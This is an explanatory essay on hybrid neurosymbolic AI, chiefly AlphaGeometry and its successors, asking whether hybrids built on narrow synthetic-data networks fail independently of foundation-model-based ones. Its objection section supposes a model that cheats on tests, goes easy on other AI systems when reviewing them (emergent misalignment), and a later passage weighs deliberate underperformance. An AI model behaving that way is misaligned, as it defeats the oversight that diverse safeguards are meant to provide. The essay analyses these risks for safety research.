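# Hybrid AI systems built on narrow synthetic-data networks compared with those built on foundation models

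## What are the two kinds of hybrid, and why might the difference matter for safety?

A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, AI system joins a neural network to a symbolic program. The network proposes something, such as a step in a proof, and the symbolic program works out what follows from it or checks whether it is correct. The best-known examples are Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students.

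The two kinds of hybrid differ in how their network was trained. Engineers trained the first AlphaGeometry's network from scratch, using only geometry proofs that a program had generated. Other hybrids use a general model such as Google's Gemini, which was already trained on a vast range of human writing. If hybrids fail differently from ordinary language models, they could catch errors that those models miss. This seems less likely when the hybrid itself contains an ordinary language model.

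### The parts and how they fit together

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs examples through the network and shifts the weights a little each time to improve the outputs. People don't write the rules that the trained network follows, and they can't simply read them off the weights. A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text, whether the text is English, computer code or a special notation for geometry.

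When engineers train a network from scratch, they start from random weights, so everything it can do comes from that training and its data. The data may be synthetic, meaning that a program or another model made the examples. The source matters because a language model that writes training examples can pass on some of its own habits, whereas a geometry program produces only theorems.

The first stage in training a general model is pretraining, in which the developer trains the network on broad data, much of it from the web. The result is a foundation model, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) defines as a large model pretrained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. Before any further training, it is called a base model. A base model can continue almost any text, but *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that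 it often behaves erratically and follows instructions badly.

Fine-tuning continues training from a model's existing weights, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Assistant training is fine-tuning that turns a base model into something like a chatbot. In the most common method, people judge the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Dung and Mai describe today's models as getting most of their capabilities in pretraining, with the later stages drawing them out. So a hybrid that borrows a pretrained model gets most of that model's capabilities, whether or not the hybrid's task needs them.

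The other half of a hybrid is a symbolic engine or a checker. A symbolic engine is a program that derives conclusions by fixed, written rules. For example, a geometry engine can derive that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, and a person can follow each step. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects what the network produces. For example, Lean, a widely used proof assistant, checks proofs written in its own formal language and rejects any step that does not follow.

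AlphaGeometry combines rules with a network because rules work well for deduction but poorly for deciding where to search for a proof. Many geometry proofs work only after someone adds a line or a point that the problem never mentioned. According to *AlphaGeometry2*, an essay by Marcus and Ernest Davis, people have built programs that prove geometry theorems since the late 1950s, but for decades no one found a really good way to choose those additions. AlphaGeometry uses the network to choose them and the engine to do the deduction.

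*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, calls this kind of arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The rules may admit a proposal, refuse it with a reason, or narrow it. In all thirteen couplings, the engine treats the model's output as data and never runs it unchecked. The catalogue also reports cases in which a model alone did as well as the hybrid or better, so adding rules does not always improve reliability.

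The checker guarantees only the result, and only in the respects it checks. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) notes that in AlphaProof, Lean guarantees that an accepted proof is correct, but the system cannot explain why its network proposed a particular lemma (an intermediate result used in a proof).

Srinivasan, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design*, use "hybrid" only for systems with distinct neural and symbolic parts, as opposed to "unified" systems, in which one mechanism does both jobs. They count it as an advantage that engineers can assemble hybrids from existing modules. This also means that an engineer can replace one network with a very different one while the system keeps its name and general shape.

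### What the component brings with it

Srinivasan and colleagues sort hybrids by whether each part mainly learns or mainly reasons. For safety, it is more useful to sort them into five steps by what the neural network inside the hybrid (the component) brings in from elsewhere.

1. No network at all. People wrote every rule, as in the early geometry provers. Strictly this is no hybrid, but it fixes the bottom of the scale.
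2. A network trained from scratch on data from the hybrid's own domain. The first AlphaGeometry belongs here. If a program made the data, the component brings in nothing about people or about AI.
3. A network pretrained on text from its own field, such as mathematics or program code. People wrote most of that text, so some human habits come with it, along with whatever stray remarks the authors left in their papers and code comments.
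4. A general base model. Its training text covers a large part of what people have put online, including a good deal about AI systems and how they behave.
5. A general model trained as an assistant. To all the material of step 4 this adds a settled way of responding, which the developer has chosen and reinforced.

The biggest jump is probably from step 3 to step 4. In language models, a persona is a character, with its dispositions, that the model can represent and act out. A model needs examples of characters to form a persona, and general web text contains millions of them, while geometry proofs contain none. A base model can continue a text in the voice of many of these characters, and assistant training then makes one of them the default. A model also has to acquire situational awareness, which is its knowledge of what it is and how people train, test and use it, together with its ability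 to act on that knowledge. Text about AI is the obvious source.

Placing a real system on the scale takes care because "based on Gemini" can mean three different things. The first is that the system uses Gemini's architecture, the layout of the network before any training. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the language model in AlphaGeometry 2 as "based on Gemini and trained from scratch". On that description, the model uses Gemini's design but none of its learned weights, so it belongs on step 2.

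Google DeepMind did use a foundation model's learned weights in developing AlphaProof. It fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into formal statements. These became practice problems for a separate network, which searched for the proofs. A foundation model can thus influence a hybrid through the hybrid's training data without being the part that proposes answers.

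Finally, a hybrid can call a finished foundation model while it runs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that searches for better algorithms this way. Two Gemini models, Flash for breadth and Pro for depth, write candidate programs. Automated evaluators run and score the programs, and the best ones go into the next round of prompts. Gemini itself is a component of this hybrid, so the hybrid includes whatever Gemini learned in training.

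### The diversity argument

The case for hybrids as a safeguard runs like this:

1. Systems that fail on different occasions protect one another.
2. Hybrids have a different design from the language models that dominate AI today.
3. Systems with different designs fail on different occasions.
4. So adding a hybrid to a group of language models adds protection.

People tend to leave the third line unsaid, and most of the trouble is there.

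The first premise is old and well founded, and safety engineers call it diverse redundancy. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes on self-driving cars, defines it as two or more systems that perform the same function but have different attributes, which makes a common cause of failure less likely. According to the notes, the benefit depends on how correlated the failures are. Failures are correlated when two systems fail on the same occasions more often than independent systems would.

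Dung and Mai calculate how the risk left by combining AI safety methods depends on whether the methods fail together. In their example, ten methods each fail one time in ten, and an accident happens only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, the risk is one in ten billion. If they coincide perfectly, the risk is one in ten, which is ten times the risk left by a single method that fails one time in a hundred.

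Cases between full independence and perfect correlation matter more in practice. If two systems each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation r, they fail together with probability p² + r·p(1 − p). When p = 0.1, independent systems fail together 1% of the time. A fairly modest correlation of 0.2 nearly triples that to 2.8%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. Some protection remains until the correlation reaches 1. This is the second system's diversity value, the safety gained by using a system whose failures do not coincide with those of the others.

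Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a method that fails more often but independently of the others over a better method that fails when they do. The same reasoning would favour a weak but unusual hybrid. However, the engineers' definition requires systems that perform the same function, so a program that can only do olympiad geometry cannot back up a model that writes software, even if the two fail independently.

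Advocates of neurosymbolic AI offer the most obvious support for the second premise. The most prominent, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, complains that with large language models (LLMs) "you can't really align them," because people instruct them not to hallucinate and they do it anyway (quoted in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call hybrids the most promising path to AI that combines pattern recognition with robust reasoning, particularly where trustworthiness matters. Chiatti and colleagues similarly argue for building formal guarantees into AI systems.

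These advocates argue instead that a hybrid, considered by itself, is more reliable than a language model. The diversity argument doesn't require this, since a hybrid that was no more reliable could still be worth having if it failed at different times. But it does require evidence that the failures happen at different times, which the advocates do not try to show.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports an experiment by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces between pegs. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the better of two purely neural robot-control models. On a four-block version that was new to it, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and both neural models failed. A hybrid working where the alternatives fail is the sort of result that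 would support the diversity argument. But Marcus acknowledges that this was one puzzle and a purpose-built system, and he describes the neurosymbolic approach as a starting point and "not a panacea".

Marcus puts both kinds of hybrid in one category. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he counts AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as neurosymbolic. He includes Claude Code because its leaked source code contains a 3,167-line symbolic kernel with 486 branch points, but the model this kernel directs is Claude, a general assistant. His category therefore runs from step 2 of the scale to step 5. That is reasonable for judging whether symbolic methods are useful, but grouping Claude Code with AlphaGeometry obscures whether a system will fail independently of Claude.

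The nearest published version of the third premise is in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025). Byzantine fault tolerance is a computing method that keeps a group of machines reliable when a limited number of them misbehave in arbitrary ways. The paper warns that this guarantee no longer holds if one design flaw can make more modules fail than the method allows for. It suggests running a completely different system, such as a simple rule-based one, beside the neural networks to cover situations that the networks might all misjudge. A rule-based system is on step 1, and the paper does not extend its suggestion to every hybrid.

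No single author seems to have stated the whole argument. The first premise comes from safety engineering, the second comes from advocates of hybrids, and the third extends work on fault tolerance. Some people doubt that hybrids can help with safety. In a LessWrong forum thread, *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, one commenter answers that no known neurosymbolic design is "meaningfully safer" than deep learning, though the commenter also calls the lack of alignment research on such designs a big mistake. That is a fair challenge to the advocates' claim, but it does not refute the diversity argument.

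### The objection

The objection grants the first premise and attacks the other two:

1. A system built on a foundation model may inherit that model's faults.
2. Many hybrids now use a foundation model as their component.
3. So those hybrids may fail together with the models they should back up.

Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many AI agents, because training a leading model costs so much that few organisations can do it. Those agents would then share failure modes, security holes and biases. Overlapping training data and training on text written by other models make this worse. One remedy they propose is to diversify the underlying models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) refers to a similar "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that when different parties adopt the same foundation model, or models trained on the same data, the same people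 tend to lose out everywhere. Neither work is about hybrids, but their reasoning doesn't depend on whether the shared model is paired with a symbolic program.

The second line describes a trend that Srinivasan and colleagues also notice, towards pretrained language models that call on theorem provers and other tools to verify their output. The unstated premise is that different designs fail in different ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives this premise little support, as it argues that organisational and architectural labels, such as "neurosymbolic", are weak proxies for independence. Still, correlated failure may be less of a problem in practice than in theory, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence for it in deployed multi-agent systems as limited so far.

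Shared errors are a milder concern than persona and situational awareness, where the objection goes beyond what Hammond and colleagues claim about shared models. Suppose a general model has picked up a disposition to cheat on tests or to go easy on other AI systems. One way this might happen is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples produces bad behaviour across many kinds of tasks. A hybrid built on that model might inherit the disposition. If the component could also tell that it was reviewing another AI's work, its failures would come when the safeguard mattered most. A component trained only on geometry proofs has no data from which to learn such a disposition.

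Defenders of hybrids can fairly reply that the checker is not shared. Lean applies the same rules to every proof, so it rejects a false proof from a badly disposed model like any other. A sound checker prevents wrong answers within its domain, but a hybrid can also fail to answer because its component never proposed the right thing, and the checker cannot supply what is missing. Two hybrids built on the same foundation model could therefore fail to solve the same problems, even with perfect checkers.

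## How does AlphaGeometry work with a network that has seen only synthetic geometry?

The first AlphaGeometry is the clearest case of a hybrid on step 2 of the scale. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain that they used synthetic data because few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a machine can check, and translating more takes a lot of work. So they wrote a program that makes up theorems and proves them, and trained the network on its output.

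### The symbolic engine

The same engine produces the training data and does the deduction when the finished system solves a problem. One half of the engine is a deductive database, a set of rules of the form "if these facts are true, so is this one". For example, if A, B, P and Q lie on one circle, then the angles APB and AQB are equal. The engine applies every rule wherever it fits, adds the new facts to those it already has, and repeats. Crisostomo (2025), in *A Look into AlphaGeometry*, an undergraduate thesis from the University of Bologna, counts 43 such rules.

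The other half does algebra. It turns facts about angles, lengths and ratios into linear equations. If s(AB) is the angle between the line AB and the horizontal, then "angle ABC equals angle XYZ" becomes

s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ).

Taking logarithms puts ratios in the same form, so AB:CD = EF:GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The engine uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, to find further equalities. For instance, given a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it finds that b = d, since both are half of a + c.

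The two halves exchange results until neither derives a new fact. The resulting set of facts, called the deduction closure, contains everything that follows from the premises by these rules. Computing it usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes on ordinary processors.

The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that purely symbolic deduction never introduces new objects. The engine therefore cannot add the auxiliary constructions, such as extra points, that many proofs need. There are infinitely many possible constructions, so a program can't try them all.

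### Making theorems with a missing piece

The program that makes the training data works in four steps.

1. It draws a random diagram. It picks actions from a fixed list, such as "take the midpoint" or "drop a perpendicular", and adds one object at a time so that the premises never contradict each other. Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of premises this way and took none from problems that people had written.
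2. The engine deduces everything it can from the diagram. It stores the facts as a graph, in which each fact has links to the earlier facts it came from.
3. The program picks a fact N and follows the links back to the premises behind it, which form a set P. This gives a theorem, "if P, then N", and the links in between are its proof.
4. The program looks for points in P that the proof uses but that nobody needs in order to draw the objects in N. It takes those points out of the premises and puts them into the proof as constructions.

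In an example from Trinh and colleagues, the fact N is that line HA is perpendicular to line BC. The proof uses two more points, D and E, which aren't needed to draw either line. The theorem therefore doesn't mention D and E, and its proof constructs them. Trinh and colleagues call these points the "dependency difference" between the conclusion and the objects it is about.

The last step works because starting with a diagram that already has a helpful point and looking for a theorem it helps to prove is much easier than finding such a point for a given theorem. The engine never has to add the point, because the random drawing already includes it. But the network trains on questions that omit the point and answers that include it, so it learns to add the point as it learns to produce the answer.

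Tracing the links back can leave in points that the proof doesn't need. The program tries deleting each subset of the auxiliary points, reruns the engine, and keeps the smallest proof that still works. Each auxiliary point that remains is one that this particular engine needs to complete the proof.

Trinh and colleagues ran the process on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. It produced about 500 million examples, of which 100 million remained after they removed duplicates. About 9 million of those contain at least one auxiliary construction. The longest proof has 247 steps, but most are short, and only about 0.05% are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof of an olympiad problem. The data contained none of the 30 olympiad problems in the main test, but did include nearly 20 problems from an older collection of well-known, moderately difficult theorems.

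### Training the network

Each example becomes a string of symbols that gives the premises, then the conclusion, then the proof. The network is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with 12 layers and 151 million weights. Its vocabulary has 757 tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, compared with tens of thousands or more in general models. It can take in at most 1,024 tokens at once, but over 90% of the training strings have fewer than 200.

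The network was trained first on all 100 million examples, then on only the 9 million with auxiliary constructions. Trinh and colleagues call the first phase pretraining, which may be confusing because the network started from random weights and was trained only on geometry in both phases.

Although the engine does all the deducing, the network benefits from training on millions of pure deductions. Whether a new point helps depends on what the engine can do with it, and the network learns from these examples how the engine's proofs usually go. The system solved 25 of the 30 test problems with both training phases, 23 without the second phase, and 21 without the first. Part of the drop to 21 may reflect less training, since the version without the first phase trained for one million steps and the full version for eleven million.

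### Solving a problem

To solve a problem, the engine first deduces all it can. If it doesn't reach the goal, the network reads the problem and proposes one construction. The engine then runs again on the larger diagram, and the two take turns until the engine reaches the goal or the system hits a limit on the number of rounds.

Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem from school geometry: if two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles at its base are equal too. In the input notation that Crisostomo documents, one way to write the problem is

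`a b = segment a b; c = on_circle c a b ? eqangle b a b c c b c a`

The first part draws a segment AB. The second puts C on the circle centered at A that passes through B, which makes AC equal to AB. The goal, written after the question mark, is to prove that the angle between the lines BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

At the start the engine knows only that AB = AC. In the illustration it finds nothing useful to deduce from this and stops. The network then proposes the midpoint of the base, which in the same notation is

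`d = midpoint d b c`

The engine can now use the fact that D is the midpoint of BC, which means that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on one line. The triangles ABD and ACD have AB = AC, BD = DC and the side AD in common, so they are congruent, and the angles ABD and DCA are equal. Because D lies on BC, these are the angles ABC and BCA, and the proof is complete.

The example is simpler than real use. In one of the proofs Crisostomo prints, the engine deduces that the base angles are equal directly from GB = GD, so it evidently has a rule for isosceles triangles and wouldn't need the midpoint. He also tried a problem from a regional round of the Italian olympiad, which the engine solved without using the network.

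The network did have to help with a problem from the 2021 Italian national olympiad, which concerns a triangle ABC and its incentre D, the centre of the circle that touches all three sides. When the engine stalled, the network proposed a new point I with CI = CA and DI = DA. This makes I the mirror image of A in the line CD. Since CD halves the angle at C, I lies on the line BC. With that point the engine finished the proof in 24 steps. The official solution doesn't use this point, and Crisostomo describes the choice as unconventional but valid. He reran the test with wider and deeper searches and got the same point each time.

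The network's most probable proposal may not help, so the system tries many. In each round, the full version keeps the 512 partial constructions that the network rates most probable and generates 32 continuations of each. One round can therefore involve 16,384 proposals, and there can be up to 16 rounds. Trinh and colleagues used four graphics processors for the network and 10,000 ordinary processors for the deduction engine. Solving a problem that takes many proposals thus depends on a great deal of deduction as well as on the network's suggestions.

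### How well it did

The main test was 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2000. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of them and the engine alone solved 14, so the network accounts for the other 11. The deductive database without the algebra solved only 7. The best earlier method, which turned each diagram into polynomial equations, solved 10. Trinh and colleagues also sent AlphaGeometry's proofs for the 2000 and 2015 contests to the coach of the US team, who recommended full marks.

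"Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations" compared other ways of choosing the points while keeping the engine the same. GPT-4, a general model, raised the engine's score from 14 to 15 when prompted to suggest constructions in the right notation. It solved no problems when asked to write whole proofs by itself. Rules of thumb that people had written for an earlier geometry program raised the engine's score from 14 to 18, with 250 processors working for an hour and a half on each problem.

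AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems with much less searching, whether it kept only 8 partial constructions instead of 512 or searched only two rounds deep. It also solved 21 when the network was trained on a fifth of the data. Judging by these figures, the network had learned a good deal about where to put points, certainly more than those heuristics contained.

One of the 25 proofs has since turned out to be wrong. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that a step in the proof for the first problem of 2020 relies on three points lying on one line, without proving that they do. They therefore count 24 proofs. The faulty step is a deduction, so the mistake came from the engine, not the network.

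### An open reproduction, and solvers with no network

In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt AlphaGeometry's engine and data generator outside Google. Their engine is about 20 times as fast as the original. They produced a million problems in 28 hours on 50 processor threads. Every problem needs auxiliary points and comes with a diagram and a machine-checkable proof. AlphaGeometry's run produced nine times as many such problems but used roughly 5,000 times as many processor-hours. So the method also works for other groups, and a university group can afford to use it.

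GenesisGeo, however, uses a pretrained model instead of reproducing the network trained from scratch. Zhu and colleagues took Qwen3-VL-2B, a text-and-image model with about two billion parameters, and trained it further on their geometry data. That puts the hybrid on step 4 of the scale or above. It solved 28 of the 30 olympiad problems from text alone, and 29 when it could also use the diagrams.

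Duan and colleagues removed the network altogether. They first tried adding points at random and, with a fast engine of their own, solved 25 of the 30 problems, the number reported for AlphaGeometry. Their full system, HAGeo, favors points that lie on a line or circle for no obvious reason, as human geometers do. It calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looks for such coincidences, for example three lines that meet at one point, or a midpoint that falls on an existing circle. It picks six of these points at random, runs the engine, and starts again with another six if that fails. With at most 4,096 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 28 of the 30.

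Thirty problems is a small test, and Duan and colleagues consider most of them fairly easy. They therefore collected 409 more, with difficulty ratings from users of a mathematics platform. The table gives the number solved in each set.

| System | What chooses the new points | Solved of 30 | Solved of 409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine | Nothing | 14 | – |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with older heuristics | Hand-written rules | 18 | – |
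| AlphaGeometry | Network trained from scratch | 25 | 177 or 112 |
| Engine of Duan and colleagues | Chance | 25 | 218 |
| HAGeo | Hand-written rules | 28 | 287 |
| GenesisGeo's engine | Hand-written rules | 26 | 270 |
| GenesisGeo, text only | Pretrained network | 28 | 270 |
| GenesisGeo, text and diagrams | Pretrained network | 29 | 278 |

On the larger set, Duan and colleagues measured 177 for AlphaGeometry, while Zhu and colleagues, using different search settings, measured 112. The large gap is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

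Most of the comparisons in the table change two things at once, so we can't conclude from them that the network was not worth having. HAGeo has different rules for choosing points and a different engine, which took 1.75 seconds on an average olympiad problem, compared with 43 seconds for AlphaGeometry's. In the test on 409 problems, Duan and colleagues stopped every run of the engine after 60 seconds, which probably hurt the slower engine more, whatever points the network had proposed. They did not test AlphaGeometry's network with the faster engine, which would have settled the question.

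Two comparisons do hold the engine fixed, but their results differ. With AlphaGeometry's engine, the network beat the older heuristics by 25 problems to 18. With GenesisGeo's engine, a much larger pretrained network beat newer heuristics by only 28 to 26 on the small set and tied with them at 270 on the large one, unless it could see the diagrams. Zhu and colleagues warn that the two search budgets are not directly comparable. Still, the most likely explanation is that the older heuristics were poor. Duan and colleagues point out that they were fixed templates, such as adding a certain midpoint whenever two other midpoints are present, and did not use the coincidences in the particular diagram.

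The network also had no clear advantage on harder problems, where choosing good points might be expected to matter most. On the 114 problems in the second- and third-hardest of five difficulty bands, AlphaGeometry and random choice both solved 15, while HAGeo solved 34 with the same number of attempts as random choice. Neither AlphaGeometry nor random choice solved any of the 22 problems in the hardest band.

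The network let AlphaGeometry's slow engine solve 25 problems by proposing better points to add, but a fast engine with well-chosen rules can solve at least as many without it. It is still impressive that the network learned where to add points from random diagrams, without being trained on what geometers look for. Even so, a team could now build a geometry prover with no learned part, on step 1 of the scale, and lose little or no performance.

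### What the network could and could not have learned

A program generated all of AlphaGeometry's training data from a known list of ingredients, so researchers can say what the data contains. Nobody can draw up such a list for a general model trained on trillions of words from the web.

The language includes constructions, of which Crisostomo lists several dozen, from free points, segments and triangles to parallel lines, reflections, tangents and the various centres of a triangle. It also includes the statements a proof can make about the resulting points: that they lie on one line or circle, that two lengths, angles or ratios are equal, that two lines are parallel or perpendicular, or that two triangles are similar or congruent. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which later extended the language, counts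 nine basic kinds of statement in the original. The language also has letters for the points, some numbers and constants such as pi, and a fixed order of premises, conclusion and proof.

From this material the network could learn the grammar of the notation, which facts tend to follow from which, and which added points tend to make a proof possible. It could also learn how the engine tends to construct proofs and when it needs an added point, since the engine generated every proof in the data and pruning kept only the auxiliary points it needed. The gain from the first training phase suggests that the network did learn some of this.

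People influenced the data only by choosing the actions used to construct the random diagrams. For example, "take the centroid" is a single action because geometers have long found centroids interesting. Trinh and colleagues think such choices are partly why the random diagrams led to known theorems. Most of the generated theorems, however, lack the symmetry that people like in a problem.

The training data contain no human language, so they include no conversations, requests or refusals, no descriptions of people, and no mention of AI, training, tests or companies that build models. The engine derived every proof by its rules, so a proof could be wrong if the engine has errors, but none was written to mislead a reader. The network learned only to predict the next symbol of these existing proofs. Nobody trained it to please a judge, and its own attempts at the test problems were never used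 to train it.

Olympiad problems tend to be symmetrical and the network's training problems mostly were not, so the network could in principle respond to that difference between test and training. This could make its proposals worse on human problems. But it could hardly lead the network to hold back deliberately, because training never included problems identified as human and did not reward treating one kind differently from the other.

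Zhu and colleagues found that GenesisGeo, which was trained on the same sort of data as AlphaGeometry, tends to fail when a problem needs a construction that was rare in training, when a few early mistakes lead the search to a dead end, or when the proof needs a longer chain of added points than the search allows. In each case the system runs out of time or attempts and returns no proof.

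## What did pretraining add when both kinds were trained on the same geometry data?

When Chervonyi and colleagues built AlphaGeometry 2, their pretrained network solved about as many olympiad problems as one they had trained from scratch, though it proposed somewhat different points. This comparison came close to a fair test of pretraining, which would train two networks on the same geometry data, start only one from pretrained weights, and pair both with the same engine. Comparing GenesisGeo, which uses a pretrained network, with the first AlphaGeometry, which does not, would not isolate the effect of pretraining because the two systems also differ in their engines, data and network size.

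### What "based on Gemini" means in AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaGeometry 2's networks use Gemini's architecture and training pipeline, but Google DeepMind said in its 2024 announcement that the language model was trained from scratch. The system therefore didn't simply replace the first AlphaGeometry's small network with Google's general-purpose Gemini. Duan and colleagues describe it as using several large language models instead of a small neural network, but not all of its networks are large. Chervonyi and colleagues show learning curves for networks with 51 million, 176 million and 3.3 billion weights, and the smallest of these is about a third of the size of the first AlphaGeometry's.

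They trained networks in three ways:

1. From scratch on text in the geometry notation, as for the first AlphaGeometry.
2. From the weights of a Gemini model pretrained on mathematics, which they fine-tuned on geometry problems in ordinary language.
3. From scratch on the text of each problem together with a picture of its diagram.

Only the second way starts from pretrained weights. In every case, the geometry data was about 300 million theorems that a program derived from random diagrams. AlphaGeometry 2 therefore belongs mostly on step 2 of the scale, though one kind of network it uses belongs on step 3. A general Gemini model can translate problems into the notation, but it does not propose points.

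### Same data, different starting weights

A Gemini model is designed for ordinary language and has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Chervonyi and colleagues first checked whether the choice of language or tokenizer affected the results.

To test the tokenizer's effect, the researchers trained networks of the same architecture with two kinds of vocabulary. One had a few thousand tokens, each standing for a complete item, such as the name of a point or a relation between lines. The other came from a general language model and had 300,000 tokens, which can split a word into pieces. Networks with either vocabulary solved the same number of olympiad problems. This surprised the researchers, because many in the field suspect that tokenizers are a major reason language models struggle with mathematics.

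To test the effect of the language, they translated all the training data out of the geometry notation and trained a new network of the same size. In their example, `coll a d g` becomes "a d g are collinear" and `cong d b d c` becomes "|d b| = |d c|". The results were again the same. Judging by that example, the translation just swaps each expression for a fixed phrase, which puts the data in a form that a pretrained model can use but adds no information about geometry or people.

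For the main comparison, they took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion weights, pretrained on public mathematics datasets, and fine-tuned it on the geometry data. On 50 olympiad problems, it did about as well as a network of the same size trained from scratch. They report the same result for larger models.

Loss measures how badly a network predicts the next token. The pretrained network's loss was lower than the other network's at first, which means its mathematical training had given it a head start. After 200 billion tokens of geometry, the two losses were the same.

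The head start probably disappeared because there was so much geometry data. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) reports that small fine-tuned models could not catch up with models trained from scratch when data for the new task was very plentiful. It suggests that pretrained weights can "ossify", or become unable to absorb new information well. The pretrained geometry network showed no such penalty, since it matched the one trained from scratch. But the result fits the broader idea that a network with enough examples of its exact task gains little from earlier training on something else. A program can generate geometry theorems almost without limit, which is not true of most subjects.

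### How much the tie in scores tells us

A tie on 50 problems is fairly weak evidence that two networks are equally skilled. The pretrained network also tied with smaller networks, even though larger networks had clearly lower losses in the learning curves. If the test missed the effect of size, it could also have missed an effect of pretraining.

Solve counts also depend heavily on the engine and the search. On the original 30 problems, AlphaGeometry 2 with a single search solved 28, no more than HAGeo did without a network. Zhu and colleagues ran AlphaGeometry 2's engine with HAGeo-style rules choosing the points, and it solved 25. A good network could therefore add only a few solved problems on this set.

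The losses are better evidence, because they did vary with network size, but Chervonyi and colleagues treat them only as a proxy for skill. The loss covers a whole proof, most of which is deduction that the engine would do anyway. It also compares the network's predictions with one particular proof, so a network that predicts a different but equally good point gets a worse loss. The comparison also shows only one training run of each kind.

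Together, the two results make it unlikely that pretraining on mathematics gave the network a large advantage, at least with this much geometry data, but a small advantage is still possible.

Pretraining may have had little to add. One of AlphaGeometry 2's networks could already solve 27 of the 50 problems, with the engine's help, after about 200 million tokens, a thousandth of the training it took for the two losses to meet. The first AlphaGeometry's final score was also 27, though it had a weaker engine. Chervonyi and colleagues don't specify whether this AlphaGeometry 2 network was pretrained. If it wasn't, a network that starts with random weights learns most of what it needs very quickly.

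### Different proposals, and searches that share facts

The pretrained network did add some variety. Chervonyi and colleagues found that the networks proposed slightly different points, even though all of them learned from the same geometry data, and that together they solved more problems than any one did alone.

Varied answers matter because a network's most probable answer is usually wrong. Of the 42 problems that the full system solved, 26 need at least one added point. When the networks gave only their most probable answer, with no search, they solved 2 of the 26. With 32 varied answers per problem, they solved 9. A full search with one network solved 22 of the 26, or 38 problems counting the 16 that need no added point.

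AlphaGeometry 2 gets further variety by running several searches at once. Its method is called Shared Knowledge Ensemble of Search Trees, or SKEST, and it works like this:

1. The system starts several searches on the same problem, with different networks and different settings.
2. Within each search, a network proposes one or more new points, and the engine deduces what it can from the enlarged diagram.
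3. If the engine reaches the goal, every search stops.
4. If it doesn't, the system saves what the engine proved to a shared database. It keeps only facts about the original problem and leaves out those that concern the added points.
5. The other searches can then use these facts in their own deductions.

The saved facts remain true without the points that helped to prove them, so a point that fails to complete the proof in one search can still help another. Suppose one network adds a midpoint M, and the engine uses M to prove that two lines in the original diagram are parallel, but then gets stuck. A second search that never added M can start from the fact that the lines are parallel, and perhaps finish the proof with a different point. Sharing facts would help little if the two networks always proposed the same points.

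Some searches add one point at a time, as the first AlphaGeometry did, while others let the network add any number. One kind of search supplies the first word of each proposal, such as "collinear" or "perpendicular", so that the network tries each type of construction equally often. Some searches keep 64 partial constructions for up to 10 rounds, and others keep 512 for up to 4 rounds.

Pretraining is only one source of this variety, since changing a network's input had much the same effect as changing its starting weights. The network that also received pictures of the diagrams was trained from scratch and, on its own, solved no more problems than the others. But it too proposed slightly different points, and adding it improved the combined result.

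It is hard to judge how much variety pretraining added, because Chervonyi and colleagues don't report how often the networks' proposals differed. They also don't compare two networks trained in the same way from different random weights. The proposals of those two networks would probably differ a little too, and only a difference beyond that would be due to pretraining.

### Where the 42 solved problems came from

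The test contains all 45 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2000 and 2024. Splitting some into parts brought the total to 50. The table shows the results on these 50 and on the original set of 30.

| System | Solved of 50 | Solved of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| First AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone | 16 | 15 |
| First AlphaGeometry | 27 | 25 |
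| AlphaGeometry 2, single search | 38 | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, full system | 42 | 30 |
| Average human gold medallist | 40.9 | 25.9 |

Adding a network and a single search to the engine accounts for the rise from 16 to 38. This shows that the network is useful, but it doesn't show that pretraining helps, because a network trained from scratch does about as well.

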